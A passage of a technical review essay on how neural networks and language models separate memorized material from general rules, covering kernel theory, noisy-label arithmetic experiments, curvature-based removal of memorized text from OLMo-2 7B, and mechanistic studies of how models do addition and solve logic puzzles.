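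Each input in their model is a list of $d$ random numbers. A hidden rule computes a weighted sum of the numbers and gives the label +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the training examples have the rule's label. The remaining fraction $\varepsilon$ are "facts", whose labels come from a coin toss. The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts.

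The *generalization error* is the share of new inputs on which the learner disagrees with the rule. The *memorization error* is the share of facts in the training set for which it fails to return the stored label. A learner that had learned the rule perfectly and nothing else would have a memorization error of 50 percent, since the facts have random labels that match the rule half the time. The learner's training data are indistinguishable from data with ordinary label noise. The only difference is in the scoring, because the memorization error counts a failure to return one of the odd labels as a mistake.

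A simple linear classifier can't keep both errors low. Farné and colleagues compared it with kernel methods, which predict the label of an input from its similarity to each training example. The *kernel* $K$ is the formula for that similarity as a function of the correlation between two inputs. When the inputs have many dimensions, only two properties of the kernel matter:

$$\mu_1^2=K'(0),\qquad \mu_\star^2=K(1)-K(0)-K'(0).$$

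Two different random inputs have a correlation close to 0, so the method can use one example to learn about another only through these small correlations. The value of $\mu_1^2$ measures how strongly the kernel responds to them, and it governs how well the method learns the rule. An input has a correlation of 1 only with itself, and $\mu_\star^2$ measures the extra similarity the kernel gives it for that match. This extra similarity lets the method memorize a corrected answer for one training example with little effect on its other answers.

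The other control is the regularization strength $\lambda$, which penalizes complicated solutions and stops the method from fitting every label. For squared error, Farné and colleagues proved that the generalization error is lowest when

$$\frac{\lambda+\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2}=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1,$$

or when $\lambda$ is as close to zero as possible, if this equation would make it negative. Regularization and private storage can thus stand in for each other, since both keep odd labels from distorting the rule. Regularization does it by leaving some of those labels unfitted, and private storage does it by fitting them separately.

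Suppose 10 percent of the examples are facts and $\mu_1^2$ is 1. A kernel then learns the rule best when $\lambda$ and $\mu_\star^2$ add up to 0.94. A kernel with $\mu_\star^2=0.94$ needs practically no regularization, so it recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel in the family. The kernel of a very wide network with a random, untrained ReLU first layer has a $\mu_\star^2$ of only 0.36, so it needs a $\lambda$ of 0.58 to learn the rule equally well, and it then fails to recall some of the facts. A kernel with $\mu_\star^2=2$ recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well.

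With two rule-following examples per dimension, the best kernels have a generalization error of 20.8 percent, compared with 20.1 percent for the best possible method, which doesn't have to recall the facts. Perfect recall adds very little error here, but the relative disadvantage grows with more data. When a large dataset grows a hundredfold, the error of these kernel methods falls to about a tenth of its previous value, while that of the best possible method falls to about a hundredth. Nobody knows whether any network can match the faster rate and still recall the facts. With the *hinge loss*, another common measure of error, the best setting for learning the rule no longer gives perfect recall.

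Kernel methods use a fixed measure of similarity, while a neural network learns its own representation. To test whether learning a representation helps, Farné and colleagues trained networks on 6,144 CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks had to learn a rule for telling cats from dogs and memorize random labels for 1,228 photographs of automobiles. The researchers then froze all but the last layer of each network and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularization.

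A two-layer network with random, untrained features got many of the automobiles wrong at the setting that worked best for new cats and dogs. Training the features reduced the problem. A trained four-layer network got every automobile right at its best setting for cats and dogs, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Automobiles also look nothing like cats or dogs, whereas an irregular verb can look just like a regular one. That similarity should make it harder to store the exception without disturbing the rule.

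### Recovering a rule from wrong answers

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on half of the sums on a dial with 113 positions, after replacing up to 80 percent of the training answers with random wrong ones. The exceptions were therefore sums that the rule also covered. Large enough networks fitted the wrong answers, but their accuracy on new sums was poor when a large share of the training answers was wrong.

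Networks trained on partly wrong labels still contained the rule for addition. Liu and Lu split each neuron's weights into frequencies, kept the strongest one and deleted the rest. With 80 percent of the labels wrong, the filtered network still answered new sums almost perfectly. The deleted part, run as its own network, kept much of the ability to reproduce the wrong answers but got few new sums right.

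A network can learn addition from data that are mostly wrong because the errors follow no pattern. At 80 percent noise, each sum has a 20 percent chance of appearing with its right answer and a 0.7 percent chance of appearing with any particular wrong one, so the right answer is 28 times as likely as any single alternative. If every wrong answer had been one too high, the network would presumably have learned that rule instead.

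Filtering by frequency works because addition on a dial has a periodic structure, which Liu and Lu knew in advance. They also tried to extract the rule by selecting whole neurons, either those with the most periodic weights or those with the greatest possible effect on the output. This improved accuracy on new sums, but much less than the filter did, even when they then filtered the selected neurons. Much of the rule is evidently stored in the same neurons as the wrong answers, so deleting neurons damages both.

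In these experiments, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the right ones. This order was also unexpected, because researchers often assume that networks learn typical examples first, and stop training early to avoid fitting wrong labels. Liu and Lu saw the same order on handwritten digits when each training step used the whole dataset, as it did in their arithmetic experiments. Most large models train on small batches, so the result may not apply to them.

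Networks trained on photographs with wrong labels may also have learned more than their test accuracy shows. As Zhang and colleagues randomized more of the labels in CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell gradually. Some of that loss may have come from how the networks turned their internal representations into answers, rather than from a failure to learn what the classes look like. In the arithmetic experiments, a network could have the skill and still score poorly on the test.

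### From one rule to many

A network can solve modular addition with an efficient rule that it learns slowly or an inefficient table that it learns quickly. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation of the sharp transition depends on there being no solutions in between. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and its circuits probably differ widely in how efficient they are and how fast they form. It could therefore acquire rules throughout training without any visible jump.

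No one has a list of the right frequencies for a language model. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one circuit in a single-layer network, and their measures apply only to that kind of task. In the experiments with wrong labels, the researchers knew which training examples were exceptions because they had created them. In ordinary text, no one has marked the exceptions, and a sentence can combine a regular pattern with an arbitrary fact.

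Nanda's network also had room for all its training answers several times over. Morris and colleagues mention a language model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. If their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, or one part in 2,000 of that text. Because the model can't store all the text, limited space pushes it to learn general patterns, which wasn't the case for Nanda's network. But 3.6 gigabytes is also enough for several thousand complete books, and we can't tell from the total which passages the model has stored or where in its weights they are.

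## Can memorized text be separated from general computation in a language model's weights?

If a language model stored its memorized text in a separate set of weights, a developer could delete those weights and leave the rest unchanged. Liu and Lu's small networks had no such separate set, because the rule and the wrong answers shared neurons. In larger networks, researchers first looked for memorized material in particular layers and neurons, and later in patterns of weights that span multiple neurons.

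### The search for a location

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found evidence against an influential 2021 view that the early layers of an image classifier generalize and the last ones memorize. They trained networks with 10 percent of the labels wrong, then reset one layer at a time to its starting weights and retrained only that layer on correctly labelled photographs. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled photographs their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce them.

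Memorization was more compact at the level of neurons. Maini and colleagues switched off the most important neurons for a photograph one by one until the network changed its answer. This took an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled photograph and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. It also did less damage to the network's other answers when the photograph was mislabelled. But the critical neurons were scattered over many layers, mostly the same ones for both kinds of photograph.

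Nobody knows in advance where a language model stores a memorized passage, so methods for locating it are hard to test. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) chose the location themselves. They made a model memorize a new sentence while allowing only a small random set of weights to change, then checked whether five localization methods could find those weights. In a second test, they switched off the neurons each method identified for passages that models had memorized in ordinary training.

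Both tests ranked the five methods in the same order. Switching off the 0.5 percent of neurons that the best method identified in Pythia-6.9B erased the model's memory of 57.7 percent of the tokens in the target passage on average. However, none of the methods could easily erase one passage without damaging other memorized passages, so the neurons they identified were not exclusive to the target passage.

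Chang and colleagues searched only the MLP layers. Huang, Yang and Potts note in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) that other work, such as *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), points to an attention head instead. Huang and colleagues suspected the search was failing because models have no mechanism dedicated to reciting memorized text.

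In one experiment, researchers continued training partly trained Pythia models in pairs. Both models in a pair got the same data, except that one also got new passages at regular intervals. Models that had trained for longer, and were therefore better at language, memorized longer stretches from the same number of repetitions. Ordinary text was usually easier to memorize than the same tokens in random order. Both results suggest that a model uses what it knows about language when it memorizes.

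Huang, Yang and Potts also used the pairs to transplant internal states. In a pair of 160-million-parameter models, the model that had never trained on the passages could already predict about a quarter of the memorized tokens. For the rest, they copied internal values into it from the model that had memorized the passage. This could make the second model produce the next token or two of the passage, but almost never four. Of the transplants at a given layer that produced the next token, usually more than half still did so when the second model's own attention or MLP layer did that layer's computation. In a few of the lowest layers the share was only about 30 percent, so those layers probably hold some of the memorized information.

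Huang, Yang and Potts concluded that verbatim memorization is bound up with general language ability and will be very hard to remove without making the model worse.

### Measuring curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for directions in the weights rather than for neurons or layers. A *direction* is a way of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. Their method depends on *loss curvature*, which is how quickly the slope of a model's error changes as its weights move in a given direction.

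The full description of the curvature is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for every weight:

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j},$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th weight. The Hessian's *eigenvectors* are directions that don't interact with each other, and the *eigenvalue* of each is the curvature along it. Near a minimum of the loss, a step of length $\epsilon$ along a direction with eigenvalue $h$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12h\epsilon^2$. A step of 0.1 adds 0.04 to the loss if the eigenvalue is 8, but only 0.0001 if it is 0.02.

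For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each weight matrix separately. Let $a$ be the list of numbers that goes into the matrix for a given token, and $g$ the list of slopes that shows how the loss would respond to a change in each number that comes out. The slope of the loss for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ is then just $g_ia_j$. K-FAC assumes that $g$ and $a$ vary independently, which gives

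$$F_W\approx G\otimes A,\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top],\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top].$$

Here $F_W$ is the weight matrix's block of the *Fisher information matrix*, which is used in place of the Hessian, and $\otimes$ means that every entry of $G$ is multiplied by every entry of $A$. The averages are over many tokens of text. To calculate $g$, the method samples the target next token from the model's own predictions, so it needs no labels. A matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its exact block would have 1.6 × 10¹⁵ entries, compared with 116 million for $G$ and $A$ together.

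The approximation also makes the eigenvectors easy to find. If $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, then $u_iv_j^\top$ is an eigenvector of the product, with curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$. It has the same shape as the weight matrix, so it can serve as one component of that matrix. It measures how much of the pattern $v_j$ is in the input and adds a matching amount of the pattern $u_i$ to the output. The whole matrix is a weighted sum of such components:

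$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j.$$

### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

To remove memorized text, Merullo and colleagues deleted the components of a language model's weights where the loss is flattest. Many earlier studies would suggest deleting the sharpest components instead, because they found that memorized examples have sharply curved losses. A small change to the relevant weights can ruin an exact stored answer, whereas an answer that follows from a general pattern is more robust.

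The reason is that they measured curvature over a large sample of text, and each memorized passage is sharp in its own direction. Suppose a sample contains a million passages. One of them has a curvature of 10,000 along a direction that doesn't matter to any of the others, so the average curvature along that direction is 0.01. Another direction, used for basic grammar, has a curvature of 1 for every passage and therefore an average of 1. The private direction is 10,000 times as sharp as the shared one for its own passage, but 100 times as flat on average. (Merullo and colleagues describe the private directions as largely cancelling out. Curvatures in the Fisher matrix are never negative, so it would be more exact to call this dilution.)

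Studies of single outputs still associate memorization with high curvature. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) uses curvature to find the parts of a generated picture that an image generator has copied. But this is the curvature of the model's probability with respect to the picture's coordinates, not of the loss with respect to the weights.

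A direction is flat on average if few inputs depend on it, regardless of what it does for them. We therefore can't tell from flatness alone whether a direction holds a stored passage or is part of a precise calculation that ordinary text seldom requires.

Before editing anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorized text relies more on flat components in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the flattest half of the components responded 23.1 percent more strongly to memorized text than to other text. The sharpest tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to the other text. These are differences of degree, so no band of components responded only to memorized text.

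### Deleting the flat components

The edit ranks the components of a weight matrix by curvature, keeps those with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the coefficients of the rest to zero. Suppose $G$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and $A$ has eigenvalues 2 and 1. The four components have curvatures of 6, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 12. To retain at least 60 percent of the total, or 7.2, the edit keeps the first two components and deletes the other two, which account for a quarter of the curvature.

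Merullo and colleagues estimated $G$ and $A$ for OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens. They then edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60 percent of the curvature. One test set contained training passages the model could recite, each with a 64-token prefix and a 48-token suffix. Another contained famous historical quotations, for which the model had to supply the last eight tokens.

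They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, a supervised method that uses a forget set of memorized passages and a retain set of ordinary text to learn which individual weights to switch off. They also tried a simpler edit based on *singular values*, which rank a matrix's components by how strongly they act on inputs in general and can be calculated from the weights alone.

| Model and edit | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on ordinary text |
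|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 7B, curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7B, singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| 1B, curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| 1B, singular values | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

The quotations gave the most striking result because no method had used them to decide what to remove. BalancedSubnet blocked passages like those in its forget set but left most of the quotations intact, while the curvature edit removed most of both kinds of text. The curvature edit therefore suits someone who wants a model to recite as little as possible, but not someone who wants to remove one book and keep the Gettysburg Address.

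A model's *perplexity* is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave it as uncertain as it is, on average, about the next token. The rise from 19.0 to 22.8 is substantial. It leaves the edited 7B model only slightly better at predicting ordinary text than the unedited 1B model, which scores 23.2.

At 7 billion parameters, editing by singular values did about as well as editing by curvature on all three measures, which weakens the case for curvature in particular. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the strongest components of a matrix may happen to line up with its most curved directions, though they didn't test this directly. Curvature did better on quotations in the 1B model, and also in an image classifier trained with 10 percent of its labels random. In the classifier, both edits cut the share of memorized wrong labels from 81.6 to 3.5 percent. After the curvature edit, the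 classifier gave the true label for 66.5 percent of the mislabeled photographs, compared with 58.9 percent after the singular-value edit. The curvature edit also raised accuracy on new photographs from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

So the classifier, like Liu and Lu's networks, had learned more about the true labels than its answers showed. Variants trained with stronger weight decay typically also had a sharper split between components that responded to memorized photographs and those that responded to other photographs.

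Some memorized text survived the edit. Huang, Yang and Potts had found that models often recite a supposedly deleted passage if the prompt starts or stops at a different point. When Merullo and colleagues varied their prompts in this way, the longest match with the original passage rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens on average. The match had risen from about 20 to about 35 tokens with two of the older methods that Huang, Yang and Potts tested.

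### Facts and sums go too

The edit damaged some abilities far more than others. The table shows the share of its original performance that the 7B model kept on selected tests of each ability.

| Kind of task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts, from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

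TriviaQA gives the cleanest comparison, because Merullo and colleagues used its questions both with and without the relevant Wikipedia page. Accuracy fell from 76.0 to 72.0 percent with the page and from 78.0 to 64.8 percent without it. The edited model could still find answers in a text, but had lost some of the facts it had stored. The loss was greatest for rare facts. Accuracy barely fell on questions about a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent on questions about companies' chief executives. This fits the dilution argument, since more of the sample depends on a common fact than on a rare one.

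Logic held up best, and accuracy on true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4 to 81.2 percent. But the range in the table leaves out some of the larger drops in the same collection of reasoning tests. Accuracy fell from 62.4 to 39.6 percent on counting objects and from 70.8 to 62.4 percent on following directions.

The decline in mathematics seems to reflect worse arithmetic more than worse reasoning. In one word problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of such problems, dropped from 67.5 to 44.7 percent. BalancedSubnet lowered GSM8K accuracy only to 61.0 percent, and accuracy on TriviaQA without the Wikipedia page only to 76.6 percent. The broader removal of memorized text came with a much larger loss of factual recall and arithmetic.

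The model may have lost arithmetic because it had memorized many sums, or because it calculated them with precise mechanisms that ordinary text rarely uses. Both explanations fit the result equally well. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that a flat direction may hold sophisticated structure rather than a stored item, and that they can only speculate about why some tasks rely on flat directions more than others. Finding out how models do arithmetic requires experiments on arithmetic itself.

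They also don't claim to have deleted any memory completely, and expect that memorized text may return after further training. The curvature estimate needs no examples of memorized text, but they used known memorized passages to choose the layers, trying many combinations to see which worked best.

### Recall that runs through reasoning

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. The study trained small transformers on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, with wrong answers given for 5 percent of the sums. For 3012 + 2473, for example, the training data gave 7143 instead of 5485. The networks eventually learned to reproduce these wrong answers and to answer new sums correctly.

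The networks learned the rule for addition before they memorized the wrong labels. Around step 4,000 of training, the main network gave the right answer to nearly all the sums with wrong labels, although it had never trained on those answers. Even after it memorized the wrong answers, it still worked out the right one before its last layer. Du and colleagues converted each layer's internal state into a prediction of the answer's first digit. One layer before the end, this prediction matched the true sum about 50 percent of the time and the memorized answer about 10 percent of the time. At the last layer, the figures were about 0 and 100 percent.

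Another task used invented people. If Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen, then the answer to "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" is Helen. Some training questions had a random wrong name as the answer. When Du and colleagues erased the information about Drew from the network's internal state, the network got worse at recalling these wrong names, even though it could have memorized them without using Drew. The effect was milder than on correct answers to new questions.

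They then traced the circuit for each ability, meaning the connections between attention heads and MLP layers that mattered most for it. In both tasks, most of the circuit for answering new questions correctly was also part of the circuit for recalling memorized wrong answers. For the sums, they could also see how individual neurons had changed. One neuron in the main network normally responded strongly when a total fell between 7,000 and 9,000. After the network memorized the false sum 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the neuron's response to that input dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, while its overall pattern of responses changed little.

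An edit can remove recall and keep reasoning even if the two share a circuit. One reason is that these circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers, and two computations can use different directions in the same layer's weights. A recall circuit that contains the reasoning circuit also has parts that reasoning doesn't use, which an edit could remove. Du and colleagues' results support this. When they replaced the MLP activity of the finished network with that of a copy saved before it had memorized the wrong answers, recall of the wrong answers fell sharply and accuracy on new sums was perfect. But a developer who wants to clean up a large language model has no copy that learned everything except the memorized text.

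So in these networks, damaging the reasoning also harms recall, but removing recall can leave the reasoning intact. I don't think this conflicts with the curvature results.

The memorized material also differs, because a false sum has a true answer that the network computes and then has to override, whereas a web page's copyright notice has no such answer, and general language ability helps supply some of its words. Huang, Yang and Potts studied passages of text, as Merullo and colleagues did, so their prediction that removing memorized text would make a model worse is the fairer one to compare with the edit. The rise in perplexity and the loss of arithmetic ability support that prediction, although far more of the text could be removed than their own tests had suggested.

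### Neurons that predict which answer will come

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) report in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* that memorization and generalization involve distinct sets of neurons. In one of their tasks, a prompt might state that Vicky is an eagle, Rose is an eagle and Rose is crimson, then ask for Vicky's colour. The inferred answer is crimson, but the training data had linked Vicky with another colour, such as red. The researchers looked for pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the statements, where the model inferred the answer to one and gave a memorized answer to the other. They then compared each neuron's activity between the two prompts.

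Memorized and inferred answers differed clearly only in the later layers. Shifting the activity of the neurons that best distinguished them changed 83.7 percent of GPT-2's memorized answers to inferred ones, and 35.8 percent of its inferred answers to memorized ones. For a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model, the figures were 65.9 and 50.9 percent.

This shows that something in the later layers influences which answer the model gives, but not that the link between Vicky and red is stored there. The neurons also transferred poorly between tasks. In another task, the Llama model had to add four numbers but give a memorized code whenever certain pairs of numbers appeared. Shifting the neurons identified in the colour task turned only 15.4 percent of the memorized codes into correct sums, compared with 92.3 percent for neurons identified in the addition task.

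After random shifts, the model never gave either answer, so the shifts evidently broke it. The paper treats their failure to produce the intended answer as evidence that the chosen neurons matter, but a gentler random change would have been a better control.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Merullo and colleagues' edit, but others have used the same approximation for related purposes. *CrispEdit* (2026) restricts changes to a model's weights to directions of low curvature, so that the model can learn new information without losing its existing abilities. Merullo and colleagues instead delete components along such directions, but both methods rely on the idea that general abilities depend little on them. *AI Engram* (2026) looks for traces of particular memories with a simpler version of K-FAC, which treats all directions on the output side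 as equally curved and uses only the matrix $A$.

The follow-up closest in subject is *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, by Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026). They compared passages memorized by the Pythia models that had more than five copies in the training data with those that had at most five. At various stages of training, they simulated one training step and measured how far it moved the weights in a direction that would help the model predict a given passage.

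For most of the training run, training on other text worked against memorizing the heavily duplicated passages and kept partly overwriting them, which would explain why the model needed so many copies to retain them. For the rarer passages, the average effect of other text was close to zero. They lay in directions that the rest of the training data hardly touched, so a few exposures were enough. This resembles the private directions in the curvature argument, although the sample was small, with 32 passages of each kind from each model.

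If rare passages are stored in weight directions that little else uses, they should be easier to remove without damaging the model's other abilities than boilerplate that appears thousands of times. Applying the curvature edit to each kind of text separately could test this.

Eichin and colleagues could also remove memorized passages from the finished model by changing a small set of influential weights, mostly in the lower layers. Huang, Yang and Potts had also found signs of stored text in low layers, yet the best edit of OLMo-2 7B was in layers 23 to 25 of 32. The difference may come from the models or the methods, or the best place to block a passage may not be where the model stores it. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that success in editing a fact through a set of weights is uncorrelated with whether the fact is stored there.

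## When a language model solves a sum or a puzzle, is it following a procedure?

The curvature edit reduced OLMo-2 7B's math performance by about a third, but neither that drop nor a correct answer is enough to tell whether the model had been looking sums up or calculating them. One test that needs no access to the weights is to change the problem so that a stored answer becomes wrong, then see whether the model still solves it.

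### Changing the puzzle

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to Knights and Knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. In one such puzzle, Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. Ben can't be a knight, because Ann would then be one too, and her statement about him would be false. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Ben instead says "at least one of us is a knave", he can't be a knave, because he would be telling the truth, which knaves never do. So Ben is now the knight and Ann the knave, and a solver who repeats the old answer gets both wrong.

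A program generated such puzzles for two to eight people and altered them. Some alterations changed only the wording, such as the names or the order of the statements. Others replaced all or part of a statement so that the solution changed. Xie and colleagues then calculated a score they call LiMem:

$$\text{LiMem}=\frac{\text{puzzles solved}-\text{puzzles solved both before and after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}.$$

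A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 50 of those 90 after the change, scores 0.40. A model that guesses blindly on two-person puzzles is right a quarter of the time, and right both before and after the change a sixteenth of the time, so it scores 0.19 without having memorized anything. The score is therefore strongest as evidence of memorization when it is higher for training puzzles than for new ones.

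Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. On the eight-person training puzzles, the memorization score was about 0.5, meaning the models could solve roughly half of those puzzles only in their original form. Changing a puzzle's logic lowered accuracy more than changing its wording. Accuracy fell almost to zero when the usual roles were reversed, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth. Xie and colleagues suspect that the usual association of knights with honesty overrode the new rule. If so, the failure came from general background knowledge rather than from memorizing a particular puzzle.

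Yet the same training also improved the models on new puzzles. Training on puzzles of one size usually raised accuracy on other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked reasoning, GPT-4o-mini solved 52 percent of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Blind guessing would solve one in 256. There are about 10²⁴ different puzzles of that size, so the training set can't have covered them all. As Llama3-8B memorized more of its training puzzles, it also became less likely to fail on a changed version of a puzzle it had solved.

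Xie and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B on puzzles in which every answer was wrong about at least one person. It still got better at new puzzles, and the reason is unclear. The researchers suggest that it learned from the roles the answers still got right. But if each possible number of errors was equally likely, an answer to a five-person puzzle had three roles wrong on average, and the most common single answer had all five wrong. Some of the gain may have come from something simpler, such as learning the expected answer format. GPT-4o-mini gained nothing from five-person puzzles when every answer was wrong, though it improved when at most half were.

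These models are now old. Even in 2024, OpenAI's o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, solved 86 percent of eight-person puzzles without any special training, while the best of the other models solved 11 percent. The finding that one round of training can produce both memorized answers and a more general ability is less dated.

### Ordinary accuracy can hide the difference

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B from one fine-tuning run on mathematics problems, saved after 3 and 10 passes over the data. The later version was slightly more accurate on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, scoring 76.4 percent against 75.6. But its perplexity on the reference solutions was several times as high, meaning that it gave much lower probabilities to valid solutions written by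 someone else.

To test whether this mattered, Ruan and colleagues added a harmless sentence to the prompt, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." Averaged over four such sentences, the earlier version scored 74.1 percent and the later one 72.4. On six other sets of mathematics and science questions, the earlier version averaged 60.2 percent and the later one 58.1. So the extra training had made the model slightly more fragile without lowering its score on the main test. The differences are small, however, and the later version did better on one of the six sets. High perplexity on one reference solution shows only that the model is more likely to produce other wording, and it may or may not have memorized that wording.

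Models fail more dramatically on altered versions of familiar brainteasers. When a brainteaser is rewritten to look the same but have a much simpler solution, models often give the solution to the original. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* calls this a clear case of overfitting, but points out that a model may go wrong on anything that resembles a famous puzzle and still reason properly about other problems. Altered problems are therefore a good way to expose stored answers, but failing one doesn't prove that the model has no procedure at all.

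Passing the altered version is ambiguous too, because that version may also be in the training data. This is hard to rule out for a popular puzzle and a model trained on much of the internet, but easier to rule out for problems that nobody had solved.

### Problems with no published answer

Suppose a language model proves a conjecture that had been open for decades, and a computer checks every step of the proof. The model can't have recited a known proof, because there wasn't one. The computer check also shows that the text is a valid proof and doesn't just resemble one.

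A long, original proof by a language model would be strong evidence of generalization, but it wouldn't show how much the model had recalled, or whether it had followed a general method for finding proofs or tried remembered techniques until one worked. Some parts of the proof might be standard arguments that the model had stored from published papers. Zhou and colleagues' small networks could add memorized values in combinations they had never trained on, and mathematicians also work partly from memory.

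A failure would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose researchers ask a model to invent a training method as good as a recent one that is absent from its training data, and the method it invents achieves only a small part of the recent one's gain. A newer model, whose training data describe the recent method, does better.

The gap between the two models may not show how much recall helps, because the newer model probably differs from the older one in other ways and may simply be better at research. A fair comparison would train the same model twice, with and without the documents that describe the method. This would apply Feldman's definition of memorization to an idea. A low score from the older model would not show that it relies on memory, since a general research skill can also fail on a hard problem. Even a small gain could come from combining older published tricks.

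### Many small rules

Addition is simple enough for researchers to study how language models do it. There are three main accounts, and the sum 36 + 59 can illustrate all of them.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including Llama3-8B. They ran a model on one problem, replaced the activity of a single component with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer shifted. About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. In the paper's example, 226 − 68, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Neurons for other patterns also add to the scores, and 158 ends up with the highest. The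 paper calls this a "bag of heuristics".

For 36 + 59, three rules of this kind would be enough. An even number plus an odd one gives an odd answer. A number one above a multiple of five plus a number one below a multiple of five gives a multiple of five. And two numbers of about this size add up to something in the nineties. The only odd multiple of five in the nineties is 95. (The real model uses many more rules, each of which contributes only a little.)

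Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one rule from their list. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 percent, and usually lowered it less on other problems. The model also had rules that applied to the problems it got wrong, but their combined support for the right answer was weaker.

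They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, beginning at the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic. The final rules accumulated gradually, and switching off the relevant neurons ruined the answers at every stage they tested. They found no sign of a separate mechanism that the rules later replaced, unlike in the small networks that first memorized modular sums and then learned to compute them as rotations around a circle.

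### Circles again

But rotation does appear in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent a number as a position on several circles and along a line, which together form a shape they call a helix. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so a number's position on the period-10 circle gives its last digit, and its position on the period-2 circle shows whether it is odd or even. To add two numbers, a model combines their positions on each circle.

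| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The circle with period 100 is enough to identify 95, but only barely, because neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart on it. The circle with period 2 puts 95 and 96 on opposite sides, so the circles with short periods help separate the right answer from its neighbours.

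In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the two helices to the final position in the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing the model's internal states with fitted helices. At some layers, a helix for the sum, described by nine numbers, preserved the answer better than a general-purpose summary with 27. They observed the input and output of the addition, but could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as Nanda's network.

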